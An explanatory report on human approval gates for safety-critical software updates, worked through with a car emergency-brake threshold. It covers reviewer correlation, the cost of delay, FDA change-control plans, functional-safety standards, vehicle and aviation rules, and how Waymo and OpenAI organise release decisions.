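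Redundancy still helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Their reply gives an average failure rate of about 0.07% for single programs and 0.004% for majority votes among three, so voting cut failures roughly seventeenfold. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the votes would have failed in only about 0.0001% of cases. Anyone who assumed independence would therefore have greatly overestimated the system's safety.

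In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the specification from Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment to AI coding agents from several companies. Of the 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests, two or more failed on the same case in 429 of a million cases, against 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs, in all three programming languages and from more than one company's agents, computed the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them. The researchers traced some other faults to an ambiguity in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought that none of their shared faults had such a cause. A shared document can therefore mislead programmers who never communicate, just as a proposer's summary can mislead two reviewers.

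Voting among three of these programs reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million. One program with 10,469 failures accounts for much of that reduction. Without it, single programs average about 173 failures per million. Voting worked well against one unusually bad program, but much less well against a mistake that many programs shared.

A second check adds somewhat more when it comes from a different source. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve AI models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs from different models raised the share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

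These experiments apply only partly to a gate. A gate needs one objection to stop an unsafe update, whereas a vote among three programs needs two of them to be correct. Reviewers also miss far more often than these programs fail, so correlation multiplies their chance of a double miss by a smaller factor. At m = 0.4, a double miss is 2.5 times as likely under perfect correlation as under independence. At m = 0.0007, the average failure rate in the 1986 experiment, it is more than 1,400 times as likely.

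Because reviewers miss unsafe proposals so often, the correlation between their misses is also easier to measure than it is for software that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for such software. A gate owner could measure the reviewers' correlation by mixing 50 deliberately unsafe proposals into the queue, with safeguards against their release. At a miss rate of m = 0.4, two reviewers would both miss about 8 of them if their misses were uncorrelated (r = 0) and about 14 if r = 0.5.

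### When redundancy lowers safety

Correlated misses can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer, but in the model they cannot make two reviewers let through more unsafe updates than one. Two reviewers do worse than one only if having a second reviewer changes how they behave, as with the reliance described above. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) described several such changes in behaviour and warned against simply adding guards at nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks.

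One danger of adding a check is a common-mode error, in which a single fault disables the whole system. An extra engine gives an aircraft more thrust in reserve, but it can also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. An extra guard may also be working for the attackers. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. A manufacturer would create a similar risk by letting each new approver edit the file that the cars download.

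Sagan also described social shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to do the job. In his illustrative model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards act independently and any one of them can stop an attack, two guards together are 84% effective, but five are only 56% effective and six are 0% effective.

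If the same 15-point loss applied to the brake's reviewers, each would catch 45% of unsafe updates instead of 60%. With independent misses, 1.5 unsafe updates would pass, still fewer than the 2 that one reviewer lets through. With a correlation of r = 0.5 between their misses, 2.1 would pass. At these levels, adding the second reviewer would do harm only if the shirking and the correlation occurred together.

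Sagan's third danger was overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Learning engineers who know that two reviewers will check their work may test it less thoroughly. If that raised the number of unsafe proposals from 5 to 8, 2.2 would pass two reviewers with m = 0.4 and r = 0.5, again more than the original 2.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that nobody had published data on how strong these effects were. He changed Sagan's model so that each added guard multiplied the others' effectiveness by 0.85 instead of subtracting 0.15. Combined effectiveness then peaked at about 92% and declined slowly. Bunn added that guards may fight harder when they think they can win, and that a larger force has enough people to put two on critical tasks. He proposed settling the matter with mock attacks, which American nuclear sites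 already staged.

*Redundancy and nuclear security* (Apostolakis, 2004) questions the comparison with spare machine parts and considers redundancy in Sagan's sense of little relevance to nuclear security. A backup engine has to be able to do the job alone, but one guard may be unable to. This objection is weaker for an approval gate, where any single reviewer can stop an update.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three mechanisms. Common-mode error made security fall as the number of guards grew, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation did not make security fall as guards were added, but it left the system more exposed to common-mode error. The simulation was built from Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows that they can produce the effect he described, but not how often they do so at real sites. For a gate, the precaution is to give each reviewer a separate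 task, such as checking the labels or rerunning the track tests, and to have each record a verdict before seeing the other's.

### The cost of waiting

So far the model has counted only unsafe updates. A gate also delays safe ones, and cars remain on the old version while they wait. The net value of a gate per proposal is

p·d·H − (1 − p)·G·[(1 − h)·w + h·W] − c

The symbols have these meanings:

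- p is the probability that a proposal is unsafe, and d is the gate's catch rate.
- H is the harm that an unsafe update would cause if released.
- G is the benefit per week of having a safe update in service.
- h is the probability of wrongly holding a safe update.
- w is the delay in weeks for a safe update that passes normally, and W is the delay for one wrongly held.
- c is the cost of the review itself.

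The formula subtracts the cost of delay and review from the harm the gate prevents. It assumes that a safe update held by mistake is eventually deployed, and that an unsafe update, once caught, never is.

Take p = 0.05, d = 0.6 and h = 0.05 as before. Suppose an unsafe update would cause €4 million of harm before the manufacturer could withdraw it, and a safe one prevents €20,000 of harm a week. A normal review takes 2 weeks and costs €10,000, while a wrongful hold lasts 12 weeks. In thousands of euros, the net value is

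0.05 × 0.6 × 4,000 − 0.95 × 20 × (0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 12) − 10 = 120 − 47.5 − 10 = 62.5

The gate is therefore worth €62,500 per proposal. With everything else unchanged, it would do more harm than good if the normal review took more than about five and a half weeks, if the catch rate fell below 29%, or if fewer than 2.4% of proposals were unsafe.

A second reviewer changes several terms. The figures in the table below are based on the assumptions that a review by two people costs €20,000 in total and takes a week longer if the second starts after the first. Where r = 0.5, that value applies to both wrongful holds and misses.

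| Reviewers | Catch rate | Wrongful holds | Normal delay | Net value per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | 5% | 2 weeks | €62,500 |
| Two in sequence, r = 0 | 84% | 9.75% | 3 weeks | €74,300 |
| Two in sequence, r = 0.5 | 72% | 7.4% | 3 weeks | €54,400 |
| Two at the same time, r = 0.5 | 72% | 7.4% | 2 weeks | €72,000 |
| Two in sequence, each catching 30%, r = 0 | 51% | 9.75% | 3 weeks | €8,300 |

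With these numbers, a second reviewer who misses many of the same things as the first still catches some additional unsafe updates, but not enough to justify an extra week. Adding that reviewer is worthwhile if both can work at the same time.

The balance also depends on the kind of update. If the brake in service has a serious defect and a safe repair would prevent €100,000 of harm a week, the single-reviewer gate loses €127,500 per proposal, mostly through delay. The manufacturer then needs a quicker review for repairs, or a way to limit the danger while the cars wait. A phased release reduces H because fewer cars receive an unsafe update before somebody notices. If H falls below about €1.9 million, the two-week review costs more than it saves.

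The formula treats p as fixed, but engineers may respond to the gate. If they test more thoroughly because a reviewer will read the original log, p falls and the gate prevents harm even if it holds no updates. If they leave the testing to the reviewer, p rises. The gate owner cannot tell which has happened from the number of updates held, because a drop in that number may mean either better proposals or less careful reviewers.

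## What regulators and standards require

Regulators partly decide for manufacturers how to trade delay against missed errors. Some must approve each significant change before release, while others approve a plan once and let the manufacturer release any update that stays within it. Their rules also differ on what counts as a change, how independent the approver must be, and whether a controller may learn in service. A strict rule is not evidence that the reviews it requires catch errors.

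### A plan approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses both approaches for medical devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged afterwards. A manufacturer generally has to file again before making a significant change. That works better for a device redesigned every few years than for one whose model is retrained every month. In 2019 the agency therefore proposed the predetermined change control plan, through which it authorises planned changes in advance, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022.

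The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 edition of the same title. The revision seems to have changed the political references more than the technical advice. The 2024 edition took its definitions of AI and machine learning from an executive order. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* records that the Trump administration rescinded that order in January 2025. The FDA Group, a private consultancy, reported that the agency had removed references to Biden-era AI policy from the new edition. FDA's summary of the new edition describes the same three-part plan, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), mentions a decision flowchart and example scenarios that were also in the earlier edition.

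The three parts, as the FDA set them out in 2024, are these:

- In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists each planned change, the reason for it, and the performance that the device must reach afterwards.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, including the acceptance criteria.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together.

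The plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, mainly those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer handles smaller changes through its usual quality system. The FDA recommends that the plan contain a limited number of specific, testable changes. Retraining on new data to improve accuracy or adding support for another camera model may qualify, but a change that gives the device a new intended use does not.

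When an update is ready, the manufacturer checks whether the plan lists the change and whether its engineers followed the protocol. If both are true, it records the change and releases the update without a new submission. Otherwise it will probably need one. In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan lists the change, but the manufacturer has to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one in the protocol. It therefore needs a new submission, even though the example mentions no fall in performance.

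FDA staff stressed in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that these plans are "fully optional". The guidance is also not binding. But a manufacturer that obtains a plan and then departs from it risks legal action, including seizure of the device. To change the plan, the manufacturer generally has to file again.

### Who approves each update under the plan

The FDA approves the plan, and the manufacturer approves each update made under it. If the manufacturer later files for another change, the FDA wants a summary of the updates already made but does not intend to re-review whether they were adequate. The FDA's independent review therefore covers the tests before they are run, while the manufacturer's own employees review the results.

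American rules barely specify how independent those people must be. Until February 2026, the quality rules required each design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. Since then, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes, the rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists to take part in design reviews but does not explicitly require an uninvolved reviewer. Manufacturers can still require one, and many already had a procedure for it.

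### The four elements of the protocol

The first element is data management, in which the manufacturer explains how it will collect and label new data and keep the test data away from the engineers who train the model. The FDA recommends that test data generally come from hospitals or other sites that did not supply the training data. If the manufacturer plans to reuse a test set, the FDA asks how the manufacturer will keep the developers from gradually learning what the set contains.

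The reference standard is the best available determination of each patient's true condition, but it can be wrong. The FDA also asks whether its errors are independent of the device's or tend to coincide with them. Correlated errors make a device look better than it is, just as correlated misses exaggerate a second reviewer's usefulness. If doctors and the model miss the same faint sign of disease, the test will count the model's answer as correct.

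The second element, retraining practices, covers which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining. The trigger might be a certain amount of new data, drift in the data, or a scheduled date. The manufacturer must also explain any planned change to the model's architecture.

For performance evaluation, the third element, the manufacturer specifies the measurements, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. If an update fails a criterion and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it must record the failure and not release the update. It may repeat the test if an analysis shows that the cause was unrelated to the planned change. This exception is reasonable if, say, a recording device broke down. But the manufacturer decides what caused the failure, so an approver should see the failed runs as well as the successful one.

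The fourth element is the update procedures, which cover how new software reaches the devices, what the manufacturer tells users, and how the manufacturer monitors performance afterwards. The agency asks, among other things, whether someone will check that alarms still work after the update and whether there are criteria for going back to the previous version.

The developers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, released a retrained version under such a plan, which the FDA had authorised with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the update had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers also compared the two versions' performance in subgroups of patients, and ensured that no patient's data appeared in more than one of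 the training, tuning and test sets. Fibresolve is a diagnostic aid rather than a controller, so its mistakes can affect patients only through a doctor's decision.

### A patient monitor, worked through

The guidance's closest parallel to the emergency brake is intensive care software. It monitors signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects the onset of physiological instability. As with the brake, the manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies.

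The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model on more data, provided that the false-alarm rate falls significantly and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies detected, stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank. If the original detected 95% of emergencies and the margin were 2 percentage points, the manufacturer would have to show that the new version detects more than 93%.

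The number of test cases needed depends on how close the new version's detection rate is to that limit. If it detects 95% of emergencies in the test, about 320 cases are enough for the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval to exceed 93%. If it detects 94%, the manufacturer needs about 1,500. Both figures treat the original's 95% as exact. An acceptance criterion that didn't specify a sample size or confidence level would leave that choice, the most important one, to the proposer.

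In the guidance's first scenario, the retrained model meets both conditions. The manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users, records the change, and releases it without another submission. In the second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would like to advertise this, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer has to file again even though the change is an improvement.

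Comparing each update with the original device prevents a gradual decline in performance. Suppose the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, and each retraining lowered sensitivity by 1.5 points. Every update would meet the 2-point margin, but after four of them sensitivity would have fallen from 95% to 89%. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent one. The law has a similar rule for manufacturers that seek clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan, they must compare the new device with the existing one as it was before any changes under the plan.

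Unlike a brake, the monitor alerts a nurse and leaves the action to her. None of the guidance's six examples acts directly on a patient's body. The ventilator software only recommends settings, and the one system that adjusts a machine by itself changes how an ultrasound scanner captures images. The agency does not exclude devices that act on patients, but it particularly encourages early discussion of plans for life-sustaining, life-supporting and implantable devices.

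### Manual and automatic updates

The agency calls an update manual if implementing it involves a human action, review or decision, and automatic if software implements it without one. The manufacturer must say whether each planned change is manual, automatic or a combination of the two.

Learning in service is therefore possible under an authorised plan, but the FDA promises only to "consider" plans for automatic changes. It says they add complexity, and that its decision will depend on the device's risks and benefits and its own experience with such plans. It suggests that manufacturers define "boundaries or guardrails" for the range of automatic updates and discuss them with the agency before filing. The guidance contains no numerical limits. For a brake, suitable guardrails might be a highest and lowest threshold, a maximum change per month, and a condition that stops the learning.

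The manufacturer must also say how often updates will occur and whether every device will receive the same updates. Local updates, which adapt a device to one hospital or patient, are harder to monitor. As calculated earlier, 3,000 relevant events without a miss put the upper bound on the miss rate at 0.1%. If those events are spread evenly across 200 hospitals, each with its own version, each version has only 15 events, and the upper bound for each rises to about 18%. Pooling the results would give a tighter bound, but only on the average miss rate across versions.

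Manufacturers were not using automatic learning when the agency issued its 2024 guidance. MedTech Dive described the AI devices then on the market as "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change in use. According to the review of biosensor regulation, an authorised plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

### How many manufacturers have a plan

Few manufacturers have taken up the option. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, searched FDA databases for AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found 794 devices, of which 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The first plan dated from the third quarter of 2023.

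The researchers also checked whether the public could find four elements of each plan: a list of modifications, a modification protocol, a plan for notifying users, and an impact assessment. They found all four for 72% of the plans, or about 31 of the 43. When an element is missing from the public record, outsiders cannot tell which tests an update had to pass, though the element may still be in the confidential file that the agency reviewed.

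Dabek and colleagues consider the low uptake a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and attribute it to barriers not yet identified. Some manufacturers may have no changes to plan. The study counted plans rather than the updates released under them, and it did not compare the safety of devices with and without plans, so it cannot show whether approving updates in advance lets through more unsafe ones than approving them individually.

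### How independent an assessor must be

American device law separates the regulator from the manufacturer but leaves most decisions about internal separation to the manufacturer. Two engineering standards address internal separation more precisely. IEC 61508 covers the functional safety of electronic control systems in general, and ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles. Both set levels of independence for assessors and require more independence as the risk increases.

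IEC 61508 distinguishes three degrees. An independent person takes no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that do the work. An independent organisation is separate in its management and other resources as well. The degree depends on the safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from 1 to 4 on which 4 demands the greatest reliability. For the development of a control system and its software, the 2010 edition sets these minimums:

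| Level | Who may assess |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | An independent person |
| SIL 2 | An independent person or department |
| SIL 3 | An independent department or organisation |
| SIL 4 | An independent organisation |

Where the table gives two options, the more independent assessor is more appropriate if the design is complex or novel, or if the team has little experience of similar work. A company introducing its first learned calibration would struggle to justify the less independent one.

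ISO 26262 grades a checker's independence from I0 to I3. At I0 the check is recommended but not required, and anyone who carries it out must not have produced the work. I1 makes the check compulsory under the same condition. At I2 the checker must also be outside the responsible team and report to a different direct superior. At I3 the checker must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority. The grade depends on what the company is checking and on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. For an overall functional safety assessment, the 2018 edition sets I0 at ASIL B, I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D, with no requirement at ASIL A.

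These grades apply to formal assessments, which cover more than a release decision, so they are a close but inexact model for a gate. They mainly measure the assessor's place in the organisation, so a gate owner who wants independent data and assumptions has to ask for them separately.

### Calibration and retraining under the standards

If a brake maker moves a threshold from 0.70 to 0.80, both standards treat this as a change, even though the program code stays the same. Under IEC 61508, a modification starts with an authorised request and an analysis of its effect on safety. The engineers then return to the earliest stage of development that the change affects and repeat the work from there. ISO 26262 covers calibration data explicitly. Companies must specify the permitted values and how they depend on one another, verify the data, and protect safety-related values against unintended changes.

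Neither standard was written with frequent retraining in mind. At SIL 2 and above, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults and against dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges its own software while running. A project may depart from this advice if it documents its reasons, but a controller that rewrites its own thresholds would be hard to defend.

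More recent documents deal with machine learning directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, describes ways to use AI in safety functions, but it is a technical report and sets no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, published the same year, covers road vehicles and extends safety work into operation, where manufacturers collect field data and periodically re-evaluate the argument that the system is safe. After retraining, the manufacturer must therefore show that the argument still holds for the new model. Like the older standards, the document leaves sample sizes and acceptable error rates to the manufacturer.

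### Chemical plants

The process industry had a formal approval step for changes long before there was interest in retraining controllers. Since 1992, an American workplace-safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119(l), has required employers who handle large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals to follow written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. Guidance attached to the rule mentions revisions to computer programs and changes to alarms and interlocks, the automatic devices that stop a process when it becomes dangerous.

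Before making a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures it alters, how long it will last, and who must authorise it. The employer must also inform and train affected workers before the process restarts. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", which meets the existing design specification.

The rule requires an authorisation procedure but lets the employer choose the approver, who could be the engineer's own manager. It has no provision on learning in service. On a plain reading, an algorithm that raised the pressure at which a reactor shuts down would need authorisation for every new value. The employer might instead write a range into the design specification and argue that a value inside it does not count as a change, but whoever approved the specification would then have to show that the whole range was safe.

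### Aircraft

European aviation law classifies design changes as minor or major. A change is major if it has an appreciable effect on the aircraft's strength, reliability, operational characteristics or other properties that bear on airworthiness. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves major changes. Approved design organisations may approve minor changes themselves, but they must have an independent function that checks the evidence of compliance.

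EASA has not finished its rules on machine learning. In a paper for aviation regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) lists two recent proposals. NPA 2025-07, from November 2025, would create detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. A proposed third issue of the agency's concept paper on AI followed in June 2026. The previous issue, from 2024, covered machine learning that assists people or works with them, and dealt with models that engineers train offline and freeze before approval. EASA described that issue as not yet definitive guidance.

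The 2026 paper includes the question of how an operator will detect deteriorating performance and drifting data after deployment, and it lists configuration control as part of the evidence for a system. It has no separate route for a model that changes itself in service, so an applicant who wanted one would have to agree the terms with the agency.

The paper also covers AI tools used by approved organisations. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but if the organisation relies on the output without that check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. Under this approach, the brake manufacturer could leave the fitting algorithm unqualified if independent engineers fully verified the threshold it produced. A reviewer who only read the algorithm's own test report would not meet that condition. EASA also warns that placing a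 human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the person's expected role is realistic.

### Software updates for cars

The brake itself comes under vehicle law. UN Regulation 156, which many countries outside the United States apply, defines software updates to include changes to configuration parameters, so a file that replaces 0.70 with 0.80 is an update.

Before a manufacturer can sell a type of car, an approval authority must certify that the manufacturer has an adequate system for managing updates. The certificate lasts up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must determine whether it affects any characteristic covered by the car's existing approvals or the safe operation of other systems. If an approved characteristic changes, the manufacturer must seek an extension or a new approval. Otherwise, it may record its assessment and release the update without further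 approval.

Much therefore depends on the manufacturer's own judgement, and the regulation does not specify how independent the employee who makes it must be. A higher threshold could leave the brake's results in the approval tests unchanged while making it worse at braking for a child who steps out from behind a lorry, and an outside authority might not look at the evidence. The authority has approved the manufacturer's process, whereas an FDA plan also lists the specific changes and the criteria each must meet.

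The regulation also requires the car to return to the previous software version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway. This requirement is narrower than the rollback in a phased release because it doesn't cover a threshold that installs correctly but turns out to be dangerous.

In February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice requiring makers of connected cars to file over-the-air updates with the authorities before sending them out. Filing gives the authorities a record of every release and a chance to intervene, but it does not by itself mean that an official has examined the tests. The notice also bars manufacturers from using an update to conceal a defect that calls for a recall. A separate national standard on vehicle software updates, GB 44496, has applied to new types of car since January 2026 and covers mostly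 the same topics as the UN regulation.

Neither the UN regulation nor the Chinese notice fits online learning well, because both concern software that a manufacturer sends to its cars. A car that adjusts its own threshold using data gathered on the road receives no such software, and it is unclear whether each new value counts as an update. The safest reading for a manufacturer is that the authority must at least know about the learning rule and its limits when it approves the car.

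### Changes fixed in advance under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives the clearest legal permission for learning in service. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to put them through a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. But for a system that continues to learn after its release, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

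Providers of many high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves under an internal procedure. Medical devices that already need an outside assessor, known as a notified body, still need one. Under the exception in Article 43(4), either an independent body or the provider itself may therefore have approved a class of changes.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give about the permitted changes, and that its concept of substantial modification has no direct equivalent in European medical-device law. The paper describes the FDA's plans as the most developed model available. Joint principles published by American, Canadian and British regulators in 2023 also call for clearly defined and verifiable changes. A European provider could follow these models, but the Act does not require it to use their four-part protocol.

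These obligations do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by existing safety laws. Even then, cars and aircraft will be largely outside these provisions, so Article 43(4) will not directly authorise a self-adjusting emergency brake. Cars and aircraft will stay under their own approval laws, and the EU must take the Act's principles into account when it revises those laws.

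### Each update or a class of updates

The case for approving each update is that the reviewer judges the version that will run, with its test results available. The reviewer can notice a problem that nobody foresaw when the criteria were set, such as a new failure at dusk. A reviewer who misses a problem in one update has another chance to catch it in the next.

The main objection to requiring human approval of each update is delay. *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* argues that revalidating every major update causes minor problems for models that engineers retrain occasionally, but major ones for models that learn in near real time. Frequent review can also become routine, and a reviewer who sees a small threshold change every Monday may pay less attention by the tenth week.

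Approval in advance saves time and sets the acceptance criteria before anyone knows the results. The proposer cannot raise the permitted loss of sensitivity after a disappointing test without going back to the approver. The approver can also put the effort of ten hurried reviews into reviewing one plan.

The earlier figures for the brake show how much the saving might be worth. A single reviewer who took two weeks and caught 60% of unsafe updates produced a net value of €62,500 per proposal. Suppose a plan replaces this review with fixed tests that take a day and a half and cost €2,000 per update. If the tests also catch 60%, the net value rises to about €103,000. Even if they caught only 40%, they would match the reviewer's net value. These sums leave out the cost of preparing and approving the plan, which matters less the more updates the plan covers.

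They also assume that an unsafe update does the same harm under either system, which may favour the plan. A mistake in the plan affects every update made under it. If its tests include no children at dusk, each new threshold will pass without that check, and several may make the brake worse in the same way before anyone reviews the criteria. A smaller permitted range limits the damage such a mistake can do.

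The manufacturer could therefore use both approaches for the brake. A plan might cover the narrow band suggested earlier, from 0.68 to 0.72, and expire after a year or a fixed number of updates. It might also require every new value to pass tests against both the original 0.70 and the version in service. The proposed 0.80 is outside that band, so the gate owner would decide on it separately.

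## How companies separate the proposing team from the approving team

The manufacturer's own employees will probably decide whether it can release the 0.80 threshold, because vehicle law leaves many such decisions to the company. Apart from the independence grades in the engineering standards, few rules specify who those employees should be or what they can refuse. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and OpenAI, which develops AI models, have each published an account of how they organise such decisions. Both accounts are self-reported, so they are evidence of what the companies intend to do, but not of what they do when a release is running late.

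### Waymo's twelve criteria

According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company holds its review before any major change, such as a safety-relevant software update, an expansion into a new area or a new type of vehicle. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. Reviewers judge each candidate release (a particular combination of software, hardware, vehicle and use) against twelve criteria. An expert formally owns each criterion and oversees the tests or analyses behind it.

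| Criterion | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how bad the result would be |
| Verification and validation | Whether each safety requirement passed its tests, and the risk from those that did not |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
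| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law in set scenarios and in service |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Scenarios likely to cause serious injury, and how often engineers discover new ones |
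| Conservative severity estimates | Software faults, rated by their worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Risks that remain above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | New hazards from cars in service, with suspension of the service as one response |

Waymo judges collision avoidance against a computer model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Its criterion closest to the brake's other problem, unnecessary braking, is impeded progress. A car that stopped for every shadow might hit very little, but this criterion penalizes those stops and includes an estimate of the collisions they contribute to. A gate for the brake needs similar criteria for both collision avoidance and unnecessary braking.

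### Targets before results

The standards that Waymo follows distinguish an acceptance criterion, which represents the absence of unreasonable risk, from a validation target, which is the value a company uses to argue that it has met the criterion (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*). For the brake, the criterion might be that the new version misses no more collisions than the one in service, and the target might be a miss rate below 0.1%.

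Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation cycle. The criterion owners recommend targets, a steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff turns the recommendations into guidance for the planned release, and a Safety Board approves that guidance, with or without changes. After the tests, each owner writes and presents a report on the release. The committee weighs all the reports and drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides whether the release met the targets.

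Another team examines the procedure itself by writing Waymo's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Certified safety experts lead this team, and its members did not develop or run the review methods. The criterion owners check that the team has described their methods correctly, and one more internal reviewer looks for bias. Waymo's 2023 paper acknowledges the concern that people who write safety cases tend to work backwards from a favourable conclusion.

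This process is weak because the same person recommends a target and later reports whether the release met it. An owner who expects the next release to score 96 can honestly recommend 95 because it looks achievable. The committee and the board can raise the target, but they depend on the owner to know what would be demanding. Waymo might answer that nobody else knows the test well enough to propose a number.

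Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the targets are. They argue that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. They also do not say who sits on the Safety Board. The review bodies include product and operations staff as well as engineers, safety specialists and lawyers, so some of the people judging a release may also want it out on time.

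### Why no single test decides

Waymo's reviewers use judgement to combine the results from all twelve criteria, and a release does not have to pass each one separately. No criterion formally outranks the others. Reviewers seldom reject a release over a single failing measure, although Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked a deployment or restricted one already under way.

One reason for this is statistical. Suppose each of twelve independent tests has a 5% chance of failing a safe release through bad luck. A safe release then fails at least one of them 46% of the time (1 − 0.95^12). Reducing that to 5% would mean lowering each test's false-failure rate to about 0.4%, which would require far more testing or more forgiving targets.

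A board with discretion can explain away an inconvenient result when it is under pressure. The brake's manufacturer could weigh most measures together but treat a few as absolute. For example, if 0.80 hits a child dummy that 0.70 avoided, the release stops even if needless braking falls by half. Having only a few absolute conditions keeps wrongful holds tolerably rare, and everyone knows beforehand which results are not open to argument.

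### Approval with conditions

When Waymo's Safety Board approves a release, it also decides how the release enters service. It can exclude conditions in which the reviewers have less confidence, such as denser fog. It sets how fast the software spreads through the fleet, caps the total mileage and divides that mileage among cities. One city may get fewer miles because its rainfall is harder to predict. These limits reduce the number of people exposed to the new software while the company checks its predictions against results on the road.

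The brake's gate owner could impose similar limits. Suppose the fleet has 100,000 cars. With the earlier figures of one relevant event per car in ten years and a miss rate of up to 0.5%, the whole fleet would meet about 770 relevant events in four weeks and miss up to 3.8 of them on average. A first stage of 1,000 cars would meet about eight and miss at most 0.04 on average. Eight events are too few to estimate the miss rate with any precision. The field-safety analysts can use the first stage to detect a jump in needless stops, but the gate owner should not treat four weeks without a miss as evidence that 0.80 misses no more collisions than 0.70.

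### Advisers and deciders at OpenAI

OpenAI gives its review body less power than Waymo gives its Safety Board. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews models that might create a risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff first compile a Capabilities Report on what the model can do. If the group finds that the model has crossed a danger threshold, it also assesses a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. OpenAI notes that both reports are similar to ones in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

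OpenAI's advisory group can recommend release, further evaluation or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board may reverse it. OpenAI says its leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and may renew the members' one-year terms.

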